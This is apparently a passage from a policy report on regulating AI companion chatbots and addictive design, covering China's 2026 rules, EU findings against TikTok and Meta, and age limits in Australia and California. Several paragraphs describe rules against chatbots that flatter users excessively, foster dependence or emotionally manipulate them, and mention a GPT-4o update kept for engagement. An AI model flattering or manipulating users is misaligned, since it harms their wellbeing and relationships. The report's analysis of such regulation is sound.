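China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover adults as well as children. They apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, but not to customer service, work assistants or education. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), the main duties are to remind users after two hours of continuous use, display a pop-up when a user shows signs of dependence, and intervene in cases of extreme distress. The rules also bar virtual romantic partners and relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

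The rules also bar providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact or induce dependence, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) ("China implements rules on human-like AI interaction"). Guo (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* ("New rules on human-like AI interaction take effect"), adds that they forbid pleasing users so excessively that it damages their real relationships, and emotionally manipulating them into unreasonable decisions.

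A rule about goals would cover a company that set out to make people dependent, but it might not cover one that kept whichever version brought the most users back, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Guo quotes Fan Kefeng of a Chinese standards institute, who says regulators still need more detailed measures and supporting standards. The duty to detect dependence will need them most, because someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may be dependent or may just enjoy it.

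### The EU's case against addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The EU has not written a list of banned features. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

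In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and similar features broke this law by pushing people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission made similar findings about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram. Those findings could cost Meta up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*).

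In a further preliminary finding on 6 November, the European Commission objected to TikTok's ranking itself. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called this the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok had identified some of these risks itself, but the Commission thinks it neither analysed them properly nor set up adequate safeguards.

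All these findings are provisional, and the companies can contest them. TikTok also uses the mechanism the Commission describes to find restaurant videos for someone in a small town, so the case depends on whether TikTok treats dangerous subjects differently. That seems a sensible distinction, because it doesn't require a regulator to prove that TikTok harms the average user, and YouTube's change for its most exposed viewers shows that a platform can limit repetition without abandoning personalisation.

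The case against infinite scroll is less certain, because the published experiments have not tested it separately. The Commission could ask TikTok and Meta to remove it for a random group of users for a year and measure their sleep, app use and wellbeing. The trial would cost the companies little and would show whether infinite scroll should be removed across the rest of Europe.

### Age limits and the right to choose

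Australia has gone furthest in restricting social media. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. This count shows that companies acted, but it does not measure wellbeing, and children may have opened other accounts or kept watching without one. The regulator has commissioned a longer evaluation.

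A law California enacted in September requires platforms either to remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for under-16s or to keep those users out. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged a veto. The group argued that the law defines "addictive" features so broadly that it amounts to a ban, and would cut young people off from essential information and experiences.

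This is a serious objection, especially for an isolated teenager whose only sympathetic company is online. A ban has one advantage over a personal limit because friends leave together, which the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiments would on average have paid to do. But those students were adults at college, and even if most users want to leave, it remains an open question what those who want to stay should have to give up.

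Adults have a stronger claim than children to decide for themselves, but age rules affect them too. Under both US chatbot laws, operators must establish that a user is an adult before lifting the child protections. An adult who declines an age check may therefore find that their companion chatbot can no longer say it is fond of them.

Defaults interfere least with people's choices, because anyone who dislikes one can change it, as most users did when Meta hid like counts. A time limit that an adult can lift works the same way. Users cannot switch off a ban on what a chatbot may express. Such bans are easiest to justify when the user never agreed to the influence, as with a plea designed to stop someone from leaving, and hardest when an adult has knowingly asked for an affectionate companion.
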